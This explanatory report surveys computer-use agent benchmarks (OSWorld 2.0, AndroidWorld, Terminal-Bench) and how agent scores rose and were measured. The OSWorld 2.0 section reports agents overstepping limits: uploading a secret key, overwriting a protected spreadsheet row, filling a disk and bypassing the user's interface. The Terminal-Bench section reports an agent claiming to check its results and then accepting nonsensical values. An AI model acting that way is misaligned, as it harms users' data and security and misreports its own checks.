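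Unclear instructions remain a problem even where the check works. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed on whether a request to align a text box on a slide referred to the box or to the text inside it. An agent must then guess what the author meant, a skill that is useful in an assistant but different from operating a program. Some agents also receive partial credit. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes OSWorld-Verified as a measure of partial progress, so published success rates slightly overstate how many tasks agents finish.

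### Other operating systems

Few people use Ubuntu or LibreOffice at work, so OSWorld scores may not carry over to more common software. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) adapted OSWorld's software to Windows, which it says had 73% of the market. The *Agent S* experiments used all 154 Windows Agent Arena tasks. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand changes on a screen, Windows tests showed a gap between people and agents similar to the one on OSWorld, especially on tasks that involve several programs. Windows Agent Arena ran its tests on many cloud machines at once, which cut a full run from more than ten hours to about 20 minutes. The XLANG Lab copied this approach for OSWorld-Verified.

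Scores on Apple computers suggest that agents' skills carry over only in part. *Qwen-CUA* includes results from MacAgentBench, a set of tasks in 25 Mac applications:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | MacAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 66.7% |

All three models scored lower on the Mac, and their ranking changed. The Mac tasks may be harder, but Claude Opus 4.8 dropped 25 points and GPT-5.5 dropped 12, which suggests that OSWorld does not reliably predict which model is better on another system.

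### OSWorld 2.0: longer tasks

The XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, when the best agents already scored well above the students on the original. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it took one action at a time, compared with about 30 on the original tasks. To keep the tests repeatable, the lab runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat.

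In one task, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines for account codes and required documents, finds receipts in an email account and matches them with charges on a bank statement. The claim also needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. One of the documents is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. A language model with a fixed set of facts plays the user and answers such questions.

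Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Scripts do most of the checking. A language model grades things like whether an email suits the situation, and these grades make up about 12% of the total score.

*OSWorld 2.0* gives the first results for models with a budget of 500 steps. The table shows each model's best run next to its score on OSWorld-Verified. Most of the OSWorld-Verified scores come from Yutori's list, but GPT-5.5's comes from *Qwen-CUA* and Claude Opus 4.8's comes from *OSWorld 2.0*.

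| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, success rate | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Cost per OSWorld 2.0 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |

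The bottom four models score within about three points of each other on OSWorld-Verified, but on OSWorld 2.0 Claude Sonnet 4.6 has nearly twice the partial score of the other three. Scores on the older benchmark had largely stopped distinguishing models of this level.

Models with similar partial scores can also differ widely in how many tasks they complete. When both could take several actions at once, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same partial score (48.9% and 49.5%), but Opus completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Using more computation mostly increased partial scores. Claude Opus 4.8 finished about eight more tasks than GPT-5.5 but used about six times as many output tokens.

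### Why agents fail the longer tasks

The models did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and the models in this comparison completed none of the longer ones.

But some short tasks were hard too. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Both figures are multiples of one ninth, so the group could be as small as nine tasks. In one booking task, an advert moves around the screen. A person can follow its close button with the mouse, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks.

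The XLANG Lab read through the runs and found that agents seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code, which had been the main problem on OSWorld in 2024. They more often lost information or failed to check their work:

- In a task about purchase orders, new chat messages changed the budget and the list of suppliers while the agent was working. The agent kept following the old rules.
- When a visa application lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted it incomplete and didn't ask the user for the missing documents.
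- In a computer-aided design task, agents read the measurements from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.
- In the expense claim, the agent checked the bank charges but submitted the form with wrong or missing details.

Agents spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing their own mistakes. This is consistent with the weak error recovery that limited the first agents, although the mistakes are now harder to spot than a misplaced click.

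The two strongest model families failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 used code, file edits or programming interfaces for 78% of its work. In the purchase-order task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly worked in the visible program and kept the file intact, but it missed an approval from a colleague. The XLANG Lab ran each model only once, so it treats these findings as descriptions, not as proof that one style works better.

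Both models also sometimes took actions a careful assistant would avoid. In one task, an agent uploaded a project containing a secret key to a code-hosting site. In another, an agent downloaded 372 megabytes of audio onto a machine with only 398 megabytes free. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the interface the user would see.

### Results since June 2026

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly, but the maintainers have revised the tasks, so only results from the same version are directly comparable. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), which presents a scaffold that combines code, page structure and screenshots, collects many of the later results. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* cites newer scores that Anthropic reported for its own models on a revised version of the tasks.

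| System | Version | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | June release | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | August release | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Hybrid Computer Use | August release | 32.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Later revision | 42.8% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Later revision | 48.7% | 81.8% |

The revisions to the benchmark probably explain only a little of the increase. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a partial score of 77.9% in early September, about three points below its score on the later revision. That difference is small compared with the 23-point gain from Claude Opus 4.8 in June to Claude Fable 5.1 in September. However, the developers reported these scores themselves, and when Yutori compiled its leaderboard, the XLANG Lab had not updated its official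 list since 25 June.

Agents that work only through the mouse and keyboard have improved less. Qwen-CUA-Max completed 21.2% of the tasks with a partial score of 53.3%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. NorthCUA's November model completed 30.6% with a partial score of 66.8%.

Costs have also fallen. Claude Opus 5 cost $28.43 per task on the official leaderboard, compared with about $72 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5's partial score was 70.6%. With the Hybrid Computer Use scaffold, it completed 35.2% of the tasks at $22.67 each.

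The success rate remains far below the partial score because missing one checkpoint fails the whole task. If every task had 27 checkpoints and an agent met each one independently, it would need to meet 97.5% of them to complete half of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completes nearly half with a partial score of 81.8%, so its misses must be concentrated in certain tasks.

Published scores also need to be compared with care because they can use different metrics and different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's chart shows success rates, while Yutori's list shows partial scores. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on 82 tasks. *OpenGCUA* (2026) uses the same subset, which leaves out the 26 tasks that need internet access. On all 108 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 68.8% with a standard interface, though that run also used a different set-up. Because the set is so small, *RSIAgent*'s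 choice to count one task that failed during set-up as zero can lower its scores by up to 1.2 points.

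## Phone control, 2024 to 2026: AndroidWorld and its successors

AndroidWorld tests whether agents can carry out everyday tasks in Android phone apps. The best published score rose from 30.6% in May 2024 to 80.2% in September 2025, level with the human baseline of 80.0%. By November 2026, five systems had reported scores of 100%. Part of the rise came from fitting agents to the benchmark's 20 apps. Models that complete about 70% of AndroidWorld's tasks complete between 10% and 46% of the tasks on a newer test with commercial apps.

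### Templates with random details

Each of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks is a template with blanks that can be filled differently in each run. One template asks the agent to create an event in the app Simple Calendar Pro and leaves the date, hour, title, description and length open. In one run, the agent might have to add a 30-minute event called "Dentist" on 20 October at 9:00. Rawles and colleagues wrote checks that work for any values. For this template, the check searches the phone's stored data for an event with the right details.

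WebArena tasks have the same answer every time, but AndroidWorld tasks have random details, so an agent that had memorised the calendar event from one run would fail the next. These details don't change the route through the app, though, so an agent that has learned where the calendar's buttons are can use that knowledge in every run. According to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, AndroidWorld doesn't systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps.

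Most earlier phone tests didn't run apps. AndroidControl contains 15,283 recorded demonstrations from 833 apps, and it scores agents by matching each action with the recorded one, as Mind2Web did for websites. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) objects that this ignores whether an agent can recover from a mistake. According to *Learning with Challenges* (2026), AndroidControl also contained factual errors that made agents look worse than they were. A later version, AndroidControl-Curated, corrects them. Wizwand's *Mobile Agent Navigation on AndroidControl 1.0 (test)* lists a best step success rate of 72.9% in January 2026. If errors were independent and any one of them ended the task, an agent with that rate would complete 4% of ten-step tasks, so the rate is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent can finish.

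### AndroidWorld scores by date

These are the main records on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard. Developers submit their own scores, which nobody verifies, and each score comes from a single run.

| Date | System | Model | What the agent reads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Accessibility tree | 30.6% |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS | Its own, 72 billion parameters | Screenshots | 46.6% |
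| March 2025 | V-Droid | Its own, 8 billion parameters | Accessibility tree | 59.5% |
| May 2025 | Seed1.5-VL | ByteDance's own | Both | 62.1% |
| June 2025 | JT-GUIAgent-V2 | Undisclosed | Screenshots | 67.2% |
| August 2025 | FinalRun | GPT-5 | Both | 76.7% |
| September 2025 | AutoGLM-Mobile | Its own, 9 billion parameters | Both | 80.2% |
| October 2025 | Droidrun | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both | 91.4% |
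| October 2025 | AGI-0 | Its own | Screenshots | 97.4% |

UI-TARS, V-Droid, Seed1.5-VL and AutoGLM-Mobile are single models run in a simple loop. The others use scaffolds with several model calls per step or extra parts such as memory and planning.

Agents reached the human baseline after 16 months. Over that time, the log-odds of success rose by 0.14 a month, the same rate as for single models on OSWorld. Including AGI-0's score from a month later raises the rate to 0.26 a month, but this depends on very few tasks. AGI-0 completed 113 of the 116 tasks. If it had completed three fewer, its log-odds would have been 0.72 lower, which is about as large as the difference between success rates of 31% and 47%.

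### Small models trained on phone tasks

AutoGLM-Mobile reached the human baseline with a model far smaller than the general models of the time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, describe how they trained it from an open model, GLM-4.1V-9B:

1. The model learned to imitate recorded demonstrations of people using phones.
2. A second model proposed reasoning for each recorded action. The team kept the reasoning that led to the same action as the person's and trained the model on it.
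3. The model attempted 2,000 training tasks from AndroidWorld and 1,103 from AndroidLab, another set of phone tasks, and received a reward only for completing a task.

The last stage is agentic reinforcement learning, which the Qwen team also used for desktop software. Shorter successful attempts received higher rewards, calculated as 1 − α(*T* − *T*min)/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps in the attempt, *T*min is the number in the shortest successful attempt and α sets the size of the penalty. With α at 1, a successful attempt twice as long as the shortest received half the reward. The team also reused rare successes on hard tasks and gradually dropped tasks that the model kept failing.

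The same method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another small open model, from 27.6% to 72.0% on AndroidWorld. GPT-4o scored 34.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 41.0%. Reinforcement learning helped less in *MobileGUI-RL* (2025), which raised the same model's score from 22.0% to 30.0%.

Small models probably did well because AndroidWorld suits this kind of training. It has only 20 apps, its templates can generate any number of practice tasks, and its checks supply the rewards. V-Droid's training data also came from AndroidWorld's apps and tasks. General models had only partly caught up by 2026. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) lists 80.2% for Gemini 3.1 and 70.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro. It lists 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, which is below V-Droid's score from March 2025.

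### What several agents add to one

Droidrun raised its score from 78.4% to 91.4% in under three weeks while listing the same two models, so the gain came mainly from its scaffold. Droidrun says a planner and an executor exchange results after each action, and a separate agent handles text editing. The most intensive work was rewording the prompts by trial and error.

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, measured the effect of a scaffold's parts more carefully, though five of the eight authors work at Minitap, which develops the system. One agent plans, another tracks progress, a third records the state of the phone, a fourth decides what to do and a fifth turns the decisions into taps and typing. The software also reads typed text back from the phone, detects loops and checks the goal before finishing. They ran three versions twice on 90 AndroidWorld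 tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro making the decisions in each:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent, without screenshots, memory or extra checks | 41.7% |
| One agent, with all of these | 53.3% |
| Five agents, with all of these | 79.4% |

Dividing the work gave the larger gain, perhaps because each agent has less to read. The simplest version often repeated a failing action or lost track of the steps it had completed. The extra agents don't need to be strong models. The success rate stayed at 79.4% when Favreau and colleagues gave every role except the decision-maker to a model with 8 billion parameters, but fell to 10.0% when they also used a weaker model for the decision-maker.

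Five agents took about twice as long per task as one. On MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short tasks on simple web pages, five agents scored 70.2%, while one agent with the same extra parts scored 78.2%.

Favreau and colleagues then improved the system over 27 rounds and tested it on new random details. It completed 98.0% of the tasks on average over three runs, up from 83.2% for the earlier version on other random details. It completed every task at least once, which is the 100% in the paper's title, and 94.0% of tasks all three times. On MobileMiniWoB++, which they had not used for development, the changes added only 7.1 points, although the earlier version had scored just 64.1%. Some of the new rules respond to particular wording in the instructions, such as a request for a route through several places. The team could therefore still fit the system to the task templates, even though the new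 random details prevented them from memorising answers.

### Repaired checks and longer time limits

Some AndroidWorld checks reject reasonable work. In one task, the agent has to find the first event after 3pm, but the check accepts only an event that starts at exactly 3pm. In another, it has to copy expenses labeled "Reimbursable" into an expense app, but the original check passes only if the agent treats the label as a marker and leaves it out of the notes. Earlier versions of Favreau and colleagues' agent failed this task in all 24 runs.

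Midscene, which reports 93.1% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, changed the benchmark before running it. Some changes only made the test more stable, such as waiting for the expense app to create its database and reading the success message again if the first attempt fails. These changes remove failures that the agent didn't cause, but they still give Midscene an advantage over teams that ran the original version.

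Midscene also changed the checks for 11 tasks. The new checks accept recipe quantities without units and the "Reimbursable" label, and they move the calendar event to one minute after the stated time. Midscene passed nine of these tasks on the first attempt. If all nine passes depended on the new checks, its score under the original checks would be 85.3%, still above the human baseline. The people who set that baseline were graded with the original checks, so some of their failures may also have been undeserved.

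Favreau and colleagues kept the original checks but ran most tasks on emulators with a newer version of Android and others on real phones. They also replaced the official step budget with a limit of 30 minutes and 400 internal steps. In 35 of the earlier version's 193 successful runs, the agent used more actions than the official budget allows. Counting those runs as failures would lower the success rate from 83.2% to 68.1%.

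Each of the five claims of 100% on the leaderboard rests on a single run. MobileRun, formerly Droidrun, used GPT-6 Astra. Favreau and colleagues found no published paper or code for Kirk Engine. According to a note on the leaderboard, AGI-0 scored 100% and its developers trained its models on AndroidWorld tasks, but the company's own report gives 97.4%.

### Independent re-runs

*AndroidFlux* (2026), a paper on how phone agents recover from failure, re-ran several systems. FinalRun scored 71.6%, compared with a previously published 97.4%. The re-run used a version of FinalRun built on M3A with added knowledge of the apps, which may not be the version behind the published score. Mobile-Agent-v3 scored 68.1% and 65.5% in two runs, compared with a published 73.3%.

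Scores for single models held up better. The published score of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B was 69.4%, and the two re-runs gave 75.9% and 66.4%. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) averaged three runs of the same model and got 69.3%. A single run can therefore be off by several points, more than the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

*AndroidFlux* also started agents on 80 tasks just after a first mistake. MobileRun with Gemini 3 Flash completed 78.8% of the tasks from a clean start and 67.5% after the mistake. Mobile-Agent-v3 fell from 57.5% to 42.5%, and a smaller version of it fell from 58.8% to 38.8%. The agents often recovered, which the formula for compounding errors does not allow for, but the mistake lowered the success rates of the four scaffolded systems by 11 to more than 20 points.

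### Harder phone benchmarks

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called AndroidWorld nearly saturated and built a harder test, *MobileWorld*, with 201 tasks. With the same GPT-5 scaffold, its tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. More of its tasks involve several apps (62.2%, compared with 9.5%). Some tasks leave out information that the agent has to ask for. For example, the user asks it to email Kevin, but his address isn't on the phone. Others let the agent call outside tools, for instance to fetch a file from a code-hosting site.

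The best scaffolded system completed 51.7% of MobileWorld's tasks, and the best single model completed 20.9%. Most single models scored below 10% on tasks that require asking the user and near zero on tasks with outside tools. These scores were low partly because the models had seldom practised such actions, so the scores may not stay low. By the summer of 2026, Alibaba had reported 82.1% for its Qwen-UI-Agent, although several of the agent's developers had also built MobileWorld.

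*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real phones with 350 tasks for 94 popular commercial apps, including video, shopping and food delivery apps. Some requests are precise, such as ordering a luxury car between two places, and others are as vague as "play something funny". The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 62.0% of the tasks.

The scores below compare AndroidWorld with harder tests. HyMobileAgent's own developers made HyMobileWorld, which runs on real phones. The AndroidWorld score for Seed1.8 comes from *UI-Mem* (2026).

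| Model | AndroidWorld | Harder benchmark | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.8 | 70.7% | AndroidDaily | 46.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | AndroidDaily | 9.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 64.2% | AndroidDaily | 42.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.3% | MobileWorld | 43.2% |
| HyMobileAgent | 82.6% | HyMobileWorld | 42.0% |

Seed1.8, a general model from ByteDance, and MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised for phones, have the same AndroidWorld score, but Seed1.8 scores 37 points higher on AndroidDaily. Specialised training evidently carried over less well to unfamiliar apps. Sui and colleagues found that general models recovered better from slow pages, pop-ups and wrong screens, while specialised models tended to continue on the wrong path or repeat themselves. AndroidWorld stopped distinguishing between agents long before they could handle the apps that people use most.

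AndroidDaily's scores are less certain than AndroidWorld's. Commercial apps don't let a script read their data, so a model judges the screenshots against written criteria instead. The model agreed with human reviewers on 87.4% of 879 runs, but it passed 274 of them and the reviewers passed only 213. The 62.0% score is therefore probably somewhat too high.

Some failures on AndroidDaily came from slow models. Gemini 3 Flash took 14.7 seconds per step, and Gemini 3 Pro took 30. In one run, the agent chose the right cinema from a list, but the app inserted a message that pushed the list down before the agent tapped, so the agent opened the wrong entry.

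## Command-line tasks, 2023 to 2026: from AgentBench to Terminal-Bench

On a command line, an agent types commands and reads text output, so it doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. In 2023, GPT-4 completed 42.4% of one set of command-line tasks, about three times its success rate on website or desktop tasks. Terminal-Bench, the main command-line benchmark since May 2025, has had six versions in a year and a half. The best score on version 2.1 reached 87.4% in September 2026, but models that scored close to 80% on that version completed about a fifth of the tasks in version 3.0.

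### Shell tasks in AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight settings. In one, the agent typed commands into the shell of a real Ubuntu system. Some of the 144 test tasks in this setting were questions with one right answer, such as how many users have a home directory outside the usual folder. Others required a change to the system, such as making all files in a directory read-only except the user's own. Liu and colleagues estimated that a task takes about eight turns.

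| Model | Shell tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 20.1% |
| Claude 2 | 18.1% |
| Best open models (Vicuna-33B and OpenChat-13B) | 15.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.7% |

Claude 2 had the second-best overall score across the eight settings but completed far fewer shell tasks than GPT-3.5. On average, the 27 models completed 10.8% of the shell tasks. Few of the failures came from garbled commands. About 75% of runs ended normally, and in nearly all the others the agent ran out of turns or kept repeating itself. About six in seven of the runs that an agent considered finished therefore had the wrong result.

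Newer versions of GPT-4 did no better. *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on a family of Chinese models, includes AgentBench scores of 40.3% for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo and 41.0% for the April 2024 version. These scores correspond to 58 and 59 of 144 tasks, compared with 61 for the June 2023 GPT-4. The best WebArena score rose from 14.41% to 23.5% over much the same period, but mainly because of better scaffolds, whereas the AgentBench runs used a simple loop of reasoning and issuing commands.

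### How Terminal-Bench tests an agent

Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a research non-profit, released Terminal-Bench on 19 May 2025. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task:

- a written instruction;
- a container, which is a sealed-off Linux system with the files and programs the task needs;
- a set of tests that a script runs when the agent has finished;
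- a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible.

As on OSWorld, the tests check only the final state. The agent must pass every test to get credit, and each task has a time limit.

Only 26 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are in software engineering. The others cover fields such as security, system administration, data science and scientific computing. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* gives an example from materials science. The agent receives a file from a Raman instrument, which shines a laser at a sample and records the spectrum of the scattered light. The sample is graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, whose spectrum has two well-known peaks. The agent must fit a curve to each peak and write its position, width, amplitude and offset to results.json.

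The programming takes a few lines of Python, but the file gives wavelengths in nanometres, while scientists usually list the peaks in wavenumbers. According to the Terminal-Bench team's launch post, an agent in the team's own scaffold, Terminus, missed this and looked for the peaks at their usual wavenumber positions. The fitted values included negative amplitudes and enormous widths. The agent wrote that it was checking whether the results made sense, and then accepted them.

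*TerminalWorld* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, argues that such tasks often differ from what developers do in a terminal, so a high score may not mean an agent is good at routine work.

### Six versions

| Version | Released | Tasks | Best published score | System | Time until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 52% | Warp | 5.7 months |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 84.7% | NexAU-AHE with GPT-5.5 | 5.9 months |
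| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 87.4% | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | About 2 months |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 42.7% | Claude Opus 5 | 1 to 2 months |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 67.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 to 3 months |
| 4.1 | Autumn 2026 | 66 | 71.2% | Copilot Fusion | |

Codex and Claude Code, the scaffolds behind most of the leading scores, are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own command-line agents.

**Version 1.0.** According to Terminal-Bench's *News*, Anthropic set a record with Claude 4 four days after the launch, and Warp, which makes terminal software, reached 52% on 25 June 2025. Other systems may have passed Warp before November. LLM Stats' *Terminal-Bench*, which lists scores for single models, ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, first at 50.0%.

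The Terminal-Bench team replaced the first version with Terminal-Bench 2.0 partly because some tasks were unreliable. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, mention a task that required downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. The team dropped this task and some easy ones, and used both people and language models to check the rest.

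Snorkel AI, a data company that contributed some of the tasks, says in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* that they were chosen to keep the best models below 50%. Developers passed that mark quickly. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2*, a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, shows the record rising from 64.9% in late 2025 to 81.8% in March 2026 (ForgeCode with GPT-5.4) and 82.0% in April (Codex with GPT-5.5). The top ten later scored between 77.3% and 84.7%, with margins of error of two to three points each, so their exact order means little.

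These records mix new models with new scaffolds. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) compares models more directly, because the company ran all 67 in Terminus 2, a simple scaffold. GPT-5, from August 2025, completed 37.08% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro reached 55.06% in November, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 67.42% in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 reached 73.20% in April. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the log-odds of success rose by an average of 0.18 a month. Vals AI then stopped testing new models on version 2.0 because it considered the benchmark saturated.

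In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine had broken because something on the internet had changed. Eight gave the agent too little time, memory or computing power for a valid solution to finish reliably. The rest had instructions that didn't match the tests. For example, one required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of a different database language.

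The repairs raised most scores without any change in the agents. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 pairs of model and scaffold on both versions. Twelve scored higher on the repaired one, and the average gain was 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, enough to overtake the same model in Terminus 2. The overall ranking barely changed, however. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

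On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where a team member ran every test, the best score in July 2026 was 83.4%, by Codex with GPT-5.5. The team had run that test on 1 May, so version 2.1 was already close to saturation when it was released. GPT-6 Astra added only four points in September.

### How version 3.0 reset the scale

Terminal-Bench 3.0 opened with 74 new tasks. The best system was GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with 34.4%, closely followed by Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code with 33.8%. The team also published both scores for six models:

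| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 2.8 |

Joining the two versions into one line would show a drop of 2.6 in July 2026, equal to more than 14 months of progress at 0.18 a month, even though the models were exactly the same. Subtracting a fixed amount isn't safe either, because the drop varies by 0.6 between models, or about three months of progress.

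The harder version separated the models better. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on 3.0. The gap in log-odds also roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.65, so the wider lead wasn't only an effect of scores moving away from the ceiling. Grok 4.5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 but behind it on 3.0.

Several changes made the tasks harder. The tasks now cover seven fields, and agents have to produce chip designs, formal mathematical proofs, engineering drawings, music scores or business decisions, as well as code. Some tasks run on several connected machines or need a graphics processor. More than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks, and subject experts checked that the instructions matched the tests. The tests run in a separate container, which makes cheating harder.

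The tasks are also much longer, judging by the cost of attempting them. In the Vals AI tests, Opus 4.8 cost $0.88 per task on version 2.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives a cost of about $6,500 for a full run of the same model on version 4.0, which consists of tasks from 3.0. Its scores are consistent with five attempts at each of 66 tasks, which would make the cost about $20 per attempt. On 4.0, Opus 4.8 ran in a different scaffold and at its highest effort setting, so not all of the 22-fold increase reflects the tasks.

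### Version 4.0: more time and fewer tasks

Some of the difficulty of version 3.0 came from its limits on time and computing power. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with generous resources to see what they needed, then gave every task a limit of eight hours. Leading models now rarely run out of time. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight: two because models refused to do them, two because solutions were public, two for unresolved faults and two because they were saturated. It counts a task as saturated when every latest-generation model, including the smaller ones, solves it in all five attempts.

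These changes helped some models far more than others. Fable 5 rose from 33.8% to 44.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 34.4% to 37.3% and Opus 4.8 from 21.1% to 23.6%. Removing tasks can't explain all of Fable 5's gain. It had passed the equivalent of 25 of the 74 tasks, so even if it had failed all eight removed tasks, its score would have risen only to 37.9%. Longer limits and repaired tasks probably account for most of the rest, so version 3.0 understated what Fable 5 could do.

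These were the successive leaders on version 4.0 by the release date of the model, each in its developer's own scaffold:

| Model | Released | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Claude Code | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Claude Code | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Claude Code | 57.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Codex | 58.2% |
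| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Claude Code | 64.8% |

The log-odds of success rose by 0.24 a month from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5, though this covers only three and a half months and each score has a margin of three to four points. Cheaper models improved as well. At the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% for about $600 per run, compared with $3,300 for Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports 50.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra in October. Its June predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 21.5%.

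By late November, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first in its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI lists only 60.9% for the same Kimi model, presumably because the scaffold or settings differed. Opus 5.5 was still ahead on that list.

Since version 4.0, a new first number has meant that the tasks or resources changed, so anyone comparing scores has to run the agents again. If only the checks change, the second number goes up and the team can rescore old runs. Version 4.1 changed only the checks, and it raised Opus 5.5's score only from 64.8% to 65.8%.

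### How long each version stayed useful

Terminal-Bench versions lasted one to six months, but only some were replaced because they had become too easy for agents. The team replaced 1.0 largely because of unreliable tasks and 3.0 mainly because of its resource limits.

It makes more sense to follow each set of tasks across its repairs. The version 2.0 tasks were the main test for about eight months, until July 2026. The best score passed 80% after four to five months, and Vals AI dropped the benchmark after seven. The tasks stopped being a useful test so quickly partly because the best systems already scored close to 65% soon after the launch. By comparison, the best score on OSWorld was 12.24% at launch, and agents took 20 months to pass its human baseline of 72.36%.

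The version 3.0 tasks were still useful in late November 2026, four months after their release, when the best score on version 4.1 was 71.2%. Reaching 80% would require the log-odds to rise by about 0.48, which would take two months at the summer's pace.

None of the release posts for the first five versions includes a human baseline, so it's impossible to tell whether a skilled system administrator would score higher or lower than 87.4% on version 2.1 in the same time.

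### Text or screen: which improved faster?

Agents' progress is likely to be faster in the terminal than in graphical interfaces because their training data contains far more typed commands than records of mouse clicks, one command can replace dozens of clicks, and text output doesn't move before the agent can act on it.

A failure from the Terminal-Bench launch post illustrates the advantage. GPT-4.1, in the Terminus scaffold, had to build a Linux kernel from source. It opened nano, a text editor that fills the terminal window and responds to key presses, though it could have edited the file with ordinary commands. It couldn't operate the editor properly and gave up, failing at the part of the task that most resembled using a screen.

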